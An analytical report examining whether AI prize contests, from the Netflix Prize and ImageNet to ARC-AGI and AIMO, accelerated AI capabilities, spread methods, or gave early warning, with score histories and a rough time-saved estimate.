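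The last 1.6 percentage points of improvement took nearly two more years and won the $1 million prize, but Netflix got most of its practical benefit from the stage that earned $50,000. A $50,000 prize alone might not have been enough, since the teams in 2007 were also hoping to win the million. Still, Netflix had set the target before it knew which improvements would be worth having.

The contest made matrix factorisation popular, though the method already existed. One entrant published a simple version on his blog within three months of the launch, while he was still competing, and many others built on it. Matrix factorisation then became a standard method for recommending products. The contest may have sped up recommendation systems by a year or two, but there is no sign that it sped up AI in general.

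Netflix removed customers' names from the contest ratings, but the data still revealed more than the company intended. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a person's public film reviews could be enough to identify that person's records. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission.

### The 2012 ImageNet challenge

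The most influential AI contest of the period had very little prize money. A team led by Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton University, collected millions of photographs and paid online workers to label them. From 2010 the organisers ran an annual challenge in which programs learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. Programs could make five guesses for each photograph, and the best entry got all five wrong on 28% of photographs in 2010 and 26% in 2011.

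In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto cut the failure rate to 15.3%, while the next-best team's rate was 26.2%. They used a convolutional neural network, a design from the 1980s that detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image, and trained it for about six days on two graphics processors made for video games. By the next year most of the leading entries used the same approach.

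This contest is the clearest example of a test that had a large effect without prize money. It was also a narrow test of behaviour, the kind Shieber had expected to reward tricks, and for two years it did reward careful hand-built methods. But its training set was big enough for a general method to perform well, and teams that had spent years designing image features by hand could see how far behind they were.

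How much the contest sped up progress is less clear. Researchers in Switzerland had already used similar networks to outscore people at recognising traffic signs in 2011, and Microsoft, Google and IBM were using neural networks for speech. Someone would probably have shown the same result on photographs within a year or two if a large labelled collection existed, but without one it could have taken longer. Nearly all of the credit therefore belongs to the people who built the collection.

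The public scores also served as a warning, because three years of results on the same scale showed how unusual the 2012 result was. That information would have been useful to a regulator, but technology companies acted on it first and used it to move faster. Within about three months, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind were bidding for a new company made up of the three Toronto researchers. Google bought it for $44 million.

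### Two language contests that general models overtook

Two contests in 2016 were close forerunners of the ARC and AIMO prizes, and entrants fell far short in both. Within four years, language models developed without prize money had reached high scores on the same kinds of question.

The Winograd Schema Challenge tested whether a program could tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The organisers expected the task to require common sense about objects and people. One of them, Charles Ortiz, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that they wanted a problem that would gauge progress in AI, and that his employer, the speech-software company Nuance, had funded the prize.

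Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that a program had to score at least 90% in each of two rounds, and come close to human performance, to win $25,000. Four teams entered six systems. The best official score on the 60 questions of the first round was 48%, or 58% after the organisers corrected a punctuation fault in the input files. If every question had offered two choices, random guessing would score at least 58% about one time in eight. According to Commonsense Reasoning, the rules also promised up to $1,000 for scores above 65%, but nobody qualified for either prize. The organisers offered the contest again for 2018 but never held it a second time, and Nuance withdrew the prize money.

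The Allen AI Science Challenge paid by rank, so it had winners. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, asked programs to answer multiple-choice science questions for 13- and 14-year-olds. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams took part over four months and 170 submitted a final program. The top three received $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 for scores between 58% and 59.3%. Guessing would score 25%, and a plain search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%.

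The winner, Chaim Linhart, relied mostly on searching textbooks and study guides, and estimated that search alone could score 55%. Most of the rest of his score came from clues such as the length of an answer or whether it was a number. These are another example of Shieber's springs. The winners had to publish their code, but it contained little that other researchers needed.

#### How the scores rose

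*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the progress that followed. In 2018, systems built on BERT, a language model from Google, still did no better than guessing on one version of the task. In May 2019, Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5% on a public set of 273 questions. By November, another group had reached 90.1%. Both took models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and trained them further on pronoun problems.

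The same thing happened with science questions. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes the Allen Institute's own system, Aristo, which scored 91.6% on questions from New York's exam for the same age group. Aristo combined eight methods, but the two built on general language models accounted for most of its success. To check for tricks of the kind Linhart had used, Clark and colleagues trained one of the language models on the answer choices without the questions. It scored only 38% across all their exam sets.

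By 2023 the extra training was unnecessary, and some sample questions in the prompt were enough. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 96.3% on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions from the Allen Institute that is unrelated to ARC-AGI, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, a larger collection of pronoun problems. None of these results comes from the hidden questions of the 2016 contests, so they don't prove that a model would have won, but the gap between 59% and 96% is too wide for the choice of questions to explain.

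The psychologist and computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned the Winograd organisers in 2011 that a prize would lead clever engineers to solve the puzzle without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, concede he was right that a high score would not prove understanding. They cite experiments in which language models' scores fell sharply once researchers tightened the marking and removed leaked clues. But Hofstadter was wrong about how high scores would come about, because the prize had ended by the time scores rose, and most of the progress came from people trying to model language in general.

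Neither contest visibly sped up this work, although researchers used their questions to measure it. The Winograd questions became a standard test after the prize money was gone. Both contests accurately showed what AI could do in 2016 but were poor guides to what it would do by 2019. All three Allen winners thought that a score of 80% would need deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge, so an official who read that could reasonably have expected it to take a long time. Repeating the tests every few months, as happened with the public Winograd set, would have corrected that impression quickly, but even there scores jumped from chance level to 90% in little more than a year.

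### What separates the cases

Prize money mattered most where companies were not yet investing, as with driverless vehicles in 2004. Companies were already investing in chess after 1989 and in language models in 2018. Kudymowa and colleagues found a similar rule of thumb in the policy literature, which recommends prizes for fields where the market invests too little. AI reasoning is now far from being such a field, because companies invest heavily in it.

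Shieber's other condition, a goal just within reach, also fits the record, but it is hard to apply in advance. In 2004 a 140-mile drive looked far away when the best vehicle managed seven, yet two races later cars were dealing with traffic. In 2016 the Winograd and Allen goals looked even further away, and general models reached comparable scores in about three years. It is more practical to check whether entrants are improving through methods that could plausibly reach the goal. The desert teams were fixing faults in vehicles that already worked for a few miles, while the Allen entrants were gaining the last few points they could get from a search engine.

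How far a result spreads depends mainly on whether the method is general. Netflix's hundreds of blended models and Deep Blue's chess chips won their contests but had few other uses, whereas researchers soon used convolutional networks to read medical scans. A sponsor can't choose which kind of method wins, but a large and varied test makes it harder for a narrow method to win. This is a problem for funders worried about speed-up, because a test designed to give an accurate score also rewards the methods most likely to advance the whole field.

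Publishing a winning method helps spread it if the method is worth copying. The Toronto team's paper and code let others repeat the result within months, whereas the Allen winners' code had little effect. Knowledge can also spread without publication. Google's car project was secret until October 2010, and the people it hired brought knowledge from the DARPA races.

Seven contests that people still remember are too few and too unusual to show which of these conditions matters most. The table's speed-up entries are judgements about what would have happened without each contest.

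| Contest | Main award | Best result | Speed-up | Spread | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin Prize, 1980–1997 | $100,000 | Deep Blue beat the world champion | Months at most; IBM had its own reasons | Search methods, mostly to similar games | Weak; public ratings were more useful |
| Loebner Prize, from 1991 | $100,000, never won; $1,500 in the first year | Half the judges fooled by nonsense | None visible | Very little | Misleading; few researchers entered |
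| DARPA races, 2004–2007 | $1 million to $2 million for first place | From 7 miles of desert to city traffic | Perhaps one to three years | Large, through people and laser scanners | Good once repeated; companies acted first |
| Netflix Prize, 2006–2009 | $1 million | 10.06% more accurate | A year or two, for recommendations only | Large within that field | Little about AI; exposed a privacy risk |
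| ImageNet challenge, 2012 | Very little | Failures cut from 26% to 15% | Perhaps a year or two, from the test | Very large | Strong; companies acted within months |
| Winograd Schema Challenge, 2016 | $25,000, never won | 58% after correction | None visible | The questions became a standard test | Right about 2016, poor guide to 2019 |
| Allen AI Science Challenge, 2016 | $50,000 | 59.3% | None visible | Little from the winning code | Right about 2016, poor guide to 2019 |

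## Testing for speed-up: contest entries against the frontier labs on ARC-AGI

Speed-up is easier to test for in the ARC contests than in the older AI contests, because entrants and frontier labs have worked on the same kinds of puzzle and most of their scores are dated. The dates show who reached each level first.

The table tracks the best scores from contest entries and from the frontier labs. Contest scores in the final rankings are from the fully private puzzles, while most lab scores are from the semi-private ones.

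| Date | Test | Best contest entry | Best frontier-lab model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | 0% (GPT-3) | Contest |
| September 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Above 40% | 18% (o1-preview) | Contest |
| November 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | 18% (o1-preview) | Contest |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | Above 75% (o3-preview) | Labs |
| Early November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | Probably lower | Probably the contest |
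| December 5, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Labs |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% at the last final ranking | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) | Labs |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | Labs, narrowly |

Contest entries outscored the frontier labs' models on ARC-AGI-1 for more than four years. The 2020 winner, who competed as icecuber, used a program that searched through combinations of simple grid operations until it found one that reproduced the examples. According to Chollet and colleagues, no entry based on a neural network got above 1% that year, and OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the public puzzles. By the end of 2023, after two more contests, the record was only 33%. That may not have been much of an advance, since an entry combining all the 2020 programs would have scored 49%.

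The record then rose from 33% to 55.5% during the five months of the 2024 contest, the first with a million-dollar purse. The prize probably caused some of that rise. But ARC Prize's *Blog* lists a record of 39% on June 21, ten days after the launch, which left very little time to start and finish new work. MindsAI, the team that reached 55.5%, had also held the 33% record and had been developing its method since 2023. It chose not to publish its 2024 code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

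Forty days after that contest closed, OpenAI announced o3-preview, which scored above 75%. The labs' earlier scores had understated what their models could do, because they came from a plain prompt and a single attempt. GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private puzzles this way. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, built a system that solved 43% by having the same model write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle and testing them on the examples. In the summer of 2024 a lab could probably have matched the contest entries if it had tried, so their long lead partly reflects the labs' lack of interest.

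Much the same happened a year later on ARC-AGI-2. The contest closed on November 3, 2025 with a best score of 24.03%, by the team NVARC. IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 · ARC-AGI-2* reports that GPT-5 and earlier models had almost no success on the test, so entrants were probably ahead at that point. By December 5, ARC Prize (2025) had verified 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The start-up Poetiq had also reached 54% by building a harness around Gemini 3 Pro.

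In 2026 a lab passed the contest's eventual winning score 116 days before submissions closed on November 2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% target. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 92.5% for GPT-5.6 on July 9, 95.0% for GPT-6 on September 2 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 on November 17.

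The final gap of four and a half points is too small to mean much. With 120 puzzles, chance in which puzzles come up typically moves a score near 90% by two or three points. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, also ran the same system several times, and its score typically varied by about two points.

Entrants reached some score levels before the labs in 2024 and 2025, which could be a sign of speed-up. But the leading entries relied on test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on each new puzzle's examples before answering. Chollet and colleagues thought this would be hard to build into commercial products and didn't expect companies to do so for a couple of years. The labs overtook the contest within weeks, mainly with models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, three months after the 2024 contest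 opened, so work on it must have begun before the million-dollar prize existed.

### Correcting for hardware and cost

This comparison is unfair to the entrants, who had to work offline on a small machine. In 2026 they had four Nvidia L4 graphics cards and 12 hours to attempt 240 puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh calculated that, within these limits, Alibaba's downloadable model Qwen3.8-27B could generate about 62,000 tokens (fragments of words) for each grid it had to solve. Chollet and colleagues noted in their report on the 2025 contest that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think once used 138,000 tokens on a single puzzle from the easier ARC-AGI-1.

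The difference in cost is larger still. ARC Prize puts the contest budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each, but priced NVARC's winning entry at 20 cents, probably because one run covers both hidden sets, 240 puzzles in all. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 a puzzle, 11 times as much as NVARC, and Poetiq's system cost about $31, or 155 times as much. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle, and the paper's own system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 87.8% at $3.98.

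Qwen3.8-27B is a better comparison for Chen's entry. Nguyen and Trinh cite ARC Prize's measurement of 42.4% for the unmodified model, at 45 cents a puzzle and without the 12-hour limit. Chen's entry scored more than twice as high on the contest machine. So among cheap systems that run offline, the contest entry was clearly ahead of an ordinary downloadable model from the same year.

One way to estimate when other developers would have reached 91.25% at that price is to look at how fast the labs' cheaper models were improving. DeepSeek's Flash models rose from 61.4% on July 31 to 78.1% on October 17, about a point and a half a week. If small downloadable models had improved at that pace from Qwen's 42.4% in mid-August, they would have reached Chen's score around the end of March 2027, and the contest would have brought it forward by about five months. Google's Flash models improved much faster,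 from 60.4% on July 21 to 89.2% on September 2. At that pace, small models would have reached Chen's score by late October, before the contest closed, and the speed-up would be zero.

Both projections are crude. Scores tend to rise more slowly near the top, which would make the speed-up larger, and the Flash models may need far more hardware than the contest allowed. Still, a reasonable guess is that the contest produced a cheap offline solver a few months earlier than it would otherwise have appeared. That could matter to a safety funder, since nobody can monitor or withdraw a program that people run on their own machines. But a program that solves ARC puzzles is not necessarily good at anything else.

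### How much the contest owed to the labs

Better models from the labs also raised scores in the contest. The ARChitects used a model from Nvidia in 2024, and NVARC used one from Alibaba in 2025. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs, which came second on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, credited better base models for part of its progress in the companion contest on interactive games. Some teams paid labs for training material. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes how Trelis spent thousands of dollars on programs written by GPT-5, Gemini and other models so that a much smaller model could learn from them.

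Nguyen and Trinh's experiments help to separate the entrants' work from the labs'. In them, switching to a newer model raised scores much more than improving the old one. Nguyen and Trinh first raised the average score of NVARC's released model from 28.96% to 33.06% by training it further on real puzzles and making better use of the four graphics cards. They then tried newer models on the same machine. Qwen3.8-27B reached 44.03%, and a larger Qwen model, which they cut down to fit and gave a tool for checking its own programs, reached 56.67%.

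The engineering around a model mattered as well. Qwen3.8-27B at first scored only 26.81% on the contest machine, and most of the rise to 44.03% came from managing its time better and having it check its answers with programs. But the unmodified model had scored roughly the same without a time limit, so Nguyen and Trinh had mostly recovered the performance lost by running it on the small machine.

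Chen finished almost 35 points higher, so this breakdown may not apply to the winning entry. Faisal also mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the running leaderboard. It beat the 2025 winner's score without starting from a lab's model, so entrants did contribute something of their own. But a good part of the jump from 24% to 91% happened because the frontier labs' models improved and the contest followed.

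### A rough estimate of the time saved

The score history can't rule out a small speed-up at the frontier. A contest might bring the labs' results forward by a day, and a table of monthly scores wouldn't show it. The alternative is to estimate how much useful effort the prize added and compare it with the effort already under way.

Entrants' total spending is the prize money times leverage. Only some of that spending is new effort, and only some of the new effort helps at the frontier. Dividing that useful new spending by the field's yearly spending gives the proportional increase in effort over one year.

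Progress doesn't rise in step with effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to queue for the same computers. The last factor is therefore the responsiveness of progress to effort. A value of 0.5 means that 10% more effort makes progress about 5% faster. Put together:

time saved in years = leverage × prize money × share that is new × share that transfers × responsiveness ÷ yearly spending

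ARC Prize offered $2 million in 2026. If entrants spent $5 per prize dollar (a leverage of 5), they spent $10 million in total. If the other three factors are each 0.5, their spending was equivalent to $1.25 million of fully effective frontier research. At field spending of $10 billion a year, it would save 0.000125 years, or about 66 minutes.

The inputs are uncertain, so the next table varies them together, keeping the prize at $2 million and the field's spending at $10 billion. The leverage figures cover the range that Kudymowa and colleagues thought likely for large prizes, and the other ranges are guesses.

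| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Share of effort that is new | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Share that transfers to the frontier | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Responsiveness of progress to effort | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Time saved | About 1 minute | About 1 hour | About 13 hours |

A leverage of 5 might be too low for the 2026 contest. Faisal reports 8,466 teams across the two Kaggle competitions, compared with 1,455 teams in 2025. At that leverage, entrants spent $10 million, or about $1,180 a team, which is plausible if many of them did little more than adjust a program someone else had shared. If the average was $4,000, entrants spent $34 million, leverage was 17, and the central estimate rises to 3.7 hours. The number of papers grew even faster, from 47 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 to 708 in 2026. (Faisal gives 90 as the 2024 figure, but Chollet and colleagues' reports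 show that it belongs to 2025.) But AI has made both programs and papers much easier to write, so the effort behind them probably grew less than their numbers did.

The central value for transfer looks high, because entrants in 2026 spent much of their effort fitting models onto four small graphics cards, which a lab with a data centre doesn't need to do. But labs also want to serve their models cheaply, so some of the tricks could help them.

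The $10 billion is an illustrative figure for spending on salaries and computing for general reasoning research, excluding the cost of serving customers. Companies don't usually report that amount separately, and the true figure for 2026 is probably higher. At $50 billion the central estimate drops to 13 minutes, and at $2 billion it rises to five and a half hours. A funder who cares about weeks or months of delay would reach the same decision with any of these figures.

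### What one good idea could do

The main objection to the formula is that it assumes research progress is proportional to hours worked. A single idea that made every lab 1% faster for a year would save 3.65 days, about 80 times the central estimate. If a contest had a one-in-80 chance of producing such an idea, that chance would add as much expected time saved as the whole formula does. The saving would be smaller if the labs would soon have found the idea themselves, and would halve if a lab would have found it six months later.

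This is a serious objection, but the field's $10 billion also pays for the people who have most of the good ideas. Entrants who spend $10 million add a thousandth to that spending. If ideas came in proportion to money, entrants would produce about one in every thousand, and the formula's responsiveness factor would already count them. The objection holds only if a dollar of contest effort yields more important ideas than a dollar spent in a lab.

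The contest might speed up capabilities, because entrants can't raise their scores by buying more computing power and so have to look for better methods. In 2024 the best contest entry scored 55.5%, while the best system on ARC Prize's other ranking, which allowed about a thousand times as much computing, scored 53.6%. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that better methods could do a great deal without massive computing power. Weeks later o3-preview beat both scores using far more computing. This doesn't prove the contest's ideas were unimportant, but the labs evidently had another way to make progress.

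A funder could reasonably add an allowance for a lucky idea. Suppose a contest has a 2% chance of producing an idea worth 1%, which someone else would have found six months later. The expected saving is 0.02 × 1.8 days, or a little under an hour, which roughly doubles the central estimate. With a 20% chance, it would be almost nine hours. Both savings are small, but a funder who believes contests often produce ideas worth 10% or more would get a much larger estimate.

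### Did ARC steer the labs?

A famous test could also affect progress by changing what the labs work on. If the labs moved 1% of a $10 billion budget to ARC-style reasoning, that would be $100 million, ten times what entrants spent in the central case. Most of this would be redirected from other work, so it would speed up AI as a whole only to the extent that the new work was more productive than the work it replaced. If it were 10% more productive, the gain would be equivalent to $10 million of extra research, which would save 4.4 hours with a responsiveness of 0.5. If it were less productive, the test would slow AI down.

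The most direct evidence of steering comes from the contest's organisers. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues wrote that seven well-funded start-ups had told them they had shifted priorities to work on ARC-AGI that year, and that several large corporate labs had started internal projects on it. They did not name the companies or indicate how many people were involved, and they had an interest in showing that the prize mattered. Still, the claim is specific and probably has some basis.

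OpenAI paid attention to the test. It told ARC Prize that it had trained the version of o3 tested in December 2024 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Including them would have taken little effort, since ARC Prize publishes them for anyone to download and train on. This shows that OpenAI wanted a good score, but not that it built o3 to get one. OpenAI was still paying attention in July 2026, when it looked into its low score on the interactive games.

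Google's models also showed signs of having been trained on ARC data. ARC Prize gives models the grids as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think's private reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does. ARC Prize concluded that its data was well represented in the model and that this familiarity was probably helping scores, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". The puzzles and thousands of discussions of them are on the public internet, so a company collecting web pages would have picked them up even if it had no interest in ARC.

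The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) goes much further, asserting that labs were tuning their systems to the test's specific logic, partly because of the million-dollar purse. The purse is an unlikely motive, because a frontier lab could not have entered its main commercial model without publishing it and running it offline on the contest machine. The article's main example, Poetiq, also isn't a frontier lab. It builds on other companies' models and said it had never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2. A few months later, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* attributed the high scores on both grid tests to real breakthroughs in capability.

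The labs' models did not improve much more on ARC than on other hard reasoning problems, whereas tuning mainly for ARC should have produced a much larger gain there. ARC Prize pointed out that in 2025 AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem in a leading university programming contest. Companies had strong commercial reasons to improve at mathematics and programming, and the same general methods raised scores on ARC's grid puzzles.

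ARC probably influenced which puzzles labs practised on and which scores they published, and it may have moved some researchers onto abstract reasoning a little sooner. There is much less evidence that it changed the main direction of research. It is also unclear how much of its influence came from the prize money. The puzzles had been public for almost five years when the million-dollar contest opened, and within six months of the opening the organisers reported that the start-ups and corporate labs had changed their priorities. That timing is the best evidence that the money, or the publicity it bought, had an effect beyond that of the test itself.

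## Testing for spread: who used the winners' methods and data

Spread is easier to observe than speed-up. The ARC and AIMO contests require winners to publish, so anyone can read a winning program and check whether later systems use it.

Removing a borrowed part from a system and measuring how much performance drops gives stronger evidence than a citation. This is easiest when a new system reuses an old winner's code. Datasets are also easy to trace when developers list what they trained on, but retraining a large model without one dataset is expensive, and few people do it. A company that hires an entrant also gains the entrant's know-how, but outsiders can't tell which parts it uses.

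A method's origin also matters. If contest entrants and a lab both use an idea from an older paper, the lab may have learned it from that paper rather than from the contest.

### Test-time training

In test-time training, the program adjusts the model's parameters for each new puzzle. Suppose a puzzle comes with three pairs of before-and-after grids. The program hides one pair, trains the model to predict it from the other two, then hides a different pair and repeats. Three pairs are very little to learn from, so the program makes more by rotating the grids, mirroring them and swapping their colours. After this brief training, the model answers the real question, and the program discards the parameter changes before the next puzzle.

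The ARChitects, who took first prize in 2024, used the same transformations to choose between possible answers. Their program used the model to estimate how likely each candidate was in several rotated and recoloured versions of the puzzle, and kept the one that scored well across them, since a correct answer should still fit the puzzle after these changes.

Image-recognition researchers were using test-time training by 2019, before MindsAI brought it to the ARC puzzles in 2023. MindsAI kept its 2024 code private, so other teams had to learn the method elsewhere, mainly from the ARChitects and from a paper by Akyürek and colleagues that won $20,000 in that year's ARC Prize paper awards.

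Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC's winning entry in 2025 built on the ARChitects' program and added many artificially generated puzzles. NVARC consisted of two Nvidia researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. Puget had been a runner-up in the 2024 paper awards with a different kind of model, so publication seems to have persuaded at least one rival to change approach. NVARC's improved version of the ARChitects' old program beat the ARChitects' own new design, which scored 16.53%, by seven and a half points.

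In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger build on NVARC by combining its program with AlexNot, a puzzle solver that contains no neural network. AlexNot alone solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It needed less than five minutes of the contest's 12 hours, which left time to run NVARC's program, and the combination scored 31.53% on the running leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh had measured an average of 28.96% for NVARC's released model, so AlexNot added perhaps two or three points, and most of the score came from NVARC's program. These figures come from separate runs, so this isn't a proper removal experiment, but few other cases come as close to one.

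So far, test-time training has spread mainly among contest entrants and academics. There is little public sign of frontier labs using it in their products, probably because they serve many customers from the same copy of a model.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, published in October 2025, won the $50,000 first prize in the 2025 ARC paper awards. It has 7 million parameters, while the language models in the leading entries have billions.

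The network keeps a current answer and a separate set of rough notes, stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times based on the puzzle, the answer and the existing notes, then uses them to revise the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. During training it gets feedback after every cycle, so it learns to repair a poor answer as well as to produce a good first one. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

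The idea came from an earlier network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which its developers had also tested on ARC puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced that model's two interacting networks with a single one. The ARC test was useful to both projects, but it is hard to say how much the prize money contributed to either.

Entrants quickly adopted the Tiny Recursive Model. According to ARC Prize (2025), NVARC's winning system included parts based on it, although the contest closed only about a month after the model's paper came out. These parts may not have mattered much, because Chollet and colleagues mention test-time training and the artificial puzzles when describing the entry, but not the Tiny Recursive Model. Another entrant, McGovern, received an honourable mention for a paper on adapting the model to new puzzles at test time.

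Later work casts some doubt on how much recursion mattered. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer (the standard design behind language models) from scratch on one consumer graphics card. Training took an hour and a half and used both the public training puzzles and the worked examples from the test puzzles. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as the Tiny Recursive Model. Both systems learn from the test puzzles' examples, which may explain more of their success than repeated revision does.

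Vakde also lists several well-known AI researchers who discussed an earlier version of this work online. Industry researchers evidently read about small puzzle solvers, but that doesn't show they use them. A network trained only on coloured grids can't hold a conversation or write software. A lab could still borrow the idea of repeatedly revising an answer, but by October 2025 the labs' own reasoning models were already doing this in words.

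### Refinement loops

In a refinement loop, a model writes a short program to turn the "before" grid into the "after" grid. The harness runs the program on the puzzle's examples and shows the model where the output is wrong. The model repairs the program and tries again. Once the program reproduces every example, the harness runs it on the real question. This works well on ARC because the harness can check a program against the examples without the final answer.

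Entrants have developed several versions. E. Pang's system saves useful pieces of code in a library and reuses them on later puzzles. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman replaced the Python programs with English instructions. xAI's Grok-4 follows each set of instructions on the examples, and the most accurate sets become the starting point for the next round. The system tries up to 40 sets per puzzle. SOAR also trains the model on its own attempts, so that it gets better at writing and repairing programs. SOAR reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1 with open models.

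The start-up Poetiq released the best-known example outside the prize contest, the harness that scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 with Gemini 3 Pro. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) describes a "self-auditing" step in which the system decides when an answer is good enough to stop. Poetiq reported a similar score using the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a puzzle. This kind of method is unusually easy to spread because anyone with access to a commercial model can use the code without training anything.

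ARC Prize says its contest "catalyzed" several of the open-source versions. That is easy to believe for Berman and Pang, who both built their systems to solve ARC puzzles. But at least one frontier lab had the basic idea earlier. In December 2023, six months before the million-dollar contest opened, Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which asks a language model to improve programs, scores the results automatically and feeds the best ones back to the model.

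ARC Prize also predicted in December 2025 that labs would build refinement loops into their commercial systems. The labs' models have since passed Poetiq's score by a wide margin. A lab could have done this by copying Poetiq, by extending research like FunSearch, or by training its model to check its own work in a longer chain of reasoning. Outsiders couldn't tell which. The labs' internal records might show how they did it, but the labs have no reason to release them.

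Berman's career is more informative. Berman's first AI research project was the first version of the ARC solver. Ten months later, Berman was training large models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Contests can evidently bring new people into work on advanced models. For someone worried that prizes speed up capabilities, this recruitment may matter more than the code, because a capable researcher can contribute for decades.

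### The 2026 ARC winner

ARC Prize announced the results only on December 4, so it is too early to look for uses of Yi-Chia Chen's winning program. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reports that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules or programs, and to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each new puzzle. The article does not explain whether Chen used both or, if so, how Chen combined them.

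How far the method spreads will depend on those details. If Chen's program relies on knowledge of coloured grids, it will probably have little use outside ARC. If it contains a general way to get much better reasoning from a small model, many developers will want it. Researchers could find out which is true by swapping in an older language model, then removing the program's other parts one at a time and testing each version on problems unrelated to ARC.

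Chen has succeeded in both contests. In July, NII introduced Chen, of Waseda University in Tokyo, as the winner of the AIMO Prize's MathCorpus and ProofPilot awards. Some olympiad mathematics skills may therefore have carried over to ARC, even if none of the code did.

### Numina and Nvidia in the AIMO Prize

The AIMO Prize has produced larger datasets than ARC, and later developers have used them more visibly. Its main contests also show how much entrants depend on models developed elsewhere. The 2026 figures in this table come from *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a paper by one of that year's entrants.

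| Contest | Entry | Score out of 50 | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Numina, winner | 29 | DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters |
| 2025 | Nvidia's team, winner | 34 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
| 2026 | Nitarach | 39.3 on average, 42 at best | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 117 billion parameters |
| 2026 | Top of the leaderboard | 46 | Not stated |

The organisers made the problems harder each year, so the scores understate the improvement. Nitarach, writing in April 2026, took the 46 from the leaderboard, so the final ranking may differ.

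Numina's model solved problems by mixing written reasoning with short Python programs, whose results it could read before continuing. It made 48 attempts at each problem and submitted the most common answer. Google researchers had already published the voting method in 2022, and a Microsoft system called ToRA had combined reasoning with code in 2023.

Numina's collection of problems and solutions, called NuminaMath, was a more original contribution. Several open projects trained on it:

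- Tülu 3, a 2024 project from the Allen Institute for AI, used about 64,000 problems from a version with code in the solutions.
- Hugging Face, which had supported Numina in the contest, used NuminaMath in training its small SmolLM2 models.
- A Stanford-led project called s1 took 30,660 of its initial 59,029 questions from NuminaMath, before cutting the full set to 1,000.

The evidence that the next AIMO winner, Nvidia's team, used NuminaMath is weaker. The team's paper, *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), cites it, but that doesn't show the team trained on it.

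Numina later also worked with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. In April 2025 they released Kimina-Prover, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. This is the most direct path from an AIMO winner to a major AI developer. Publicity from the win probably contributed to the collaboration, but open mathematical data is Numina's main purpose, so it would probably have released a similar dataset without the prize, perhaps later and with less attention.

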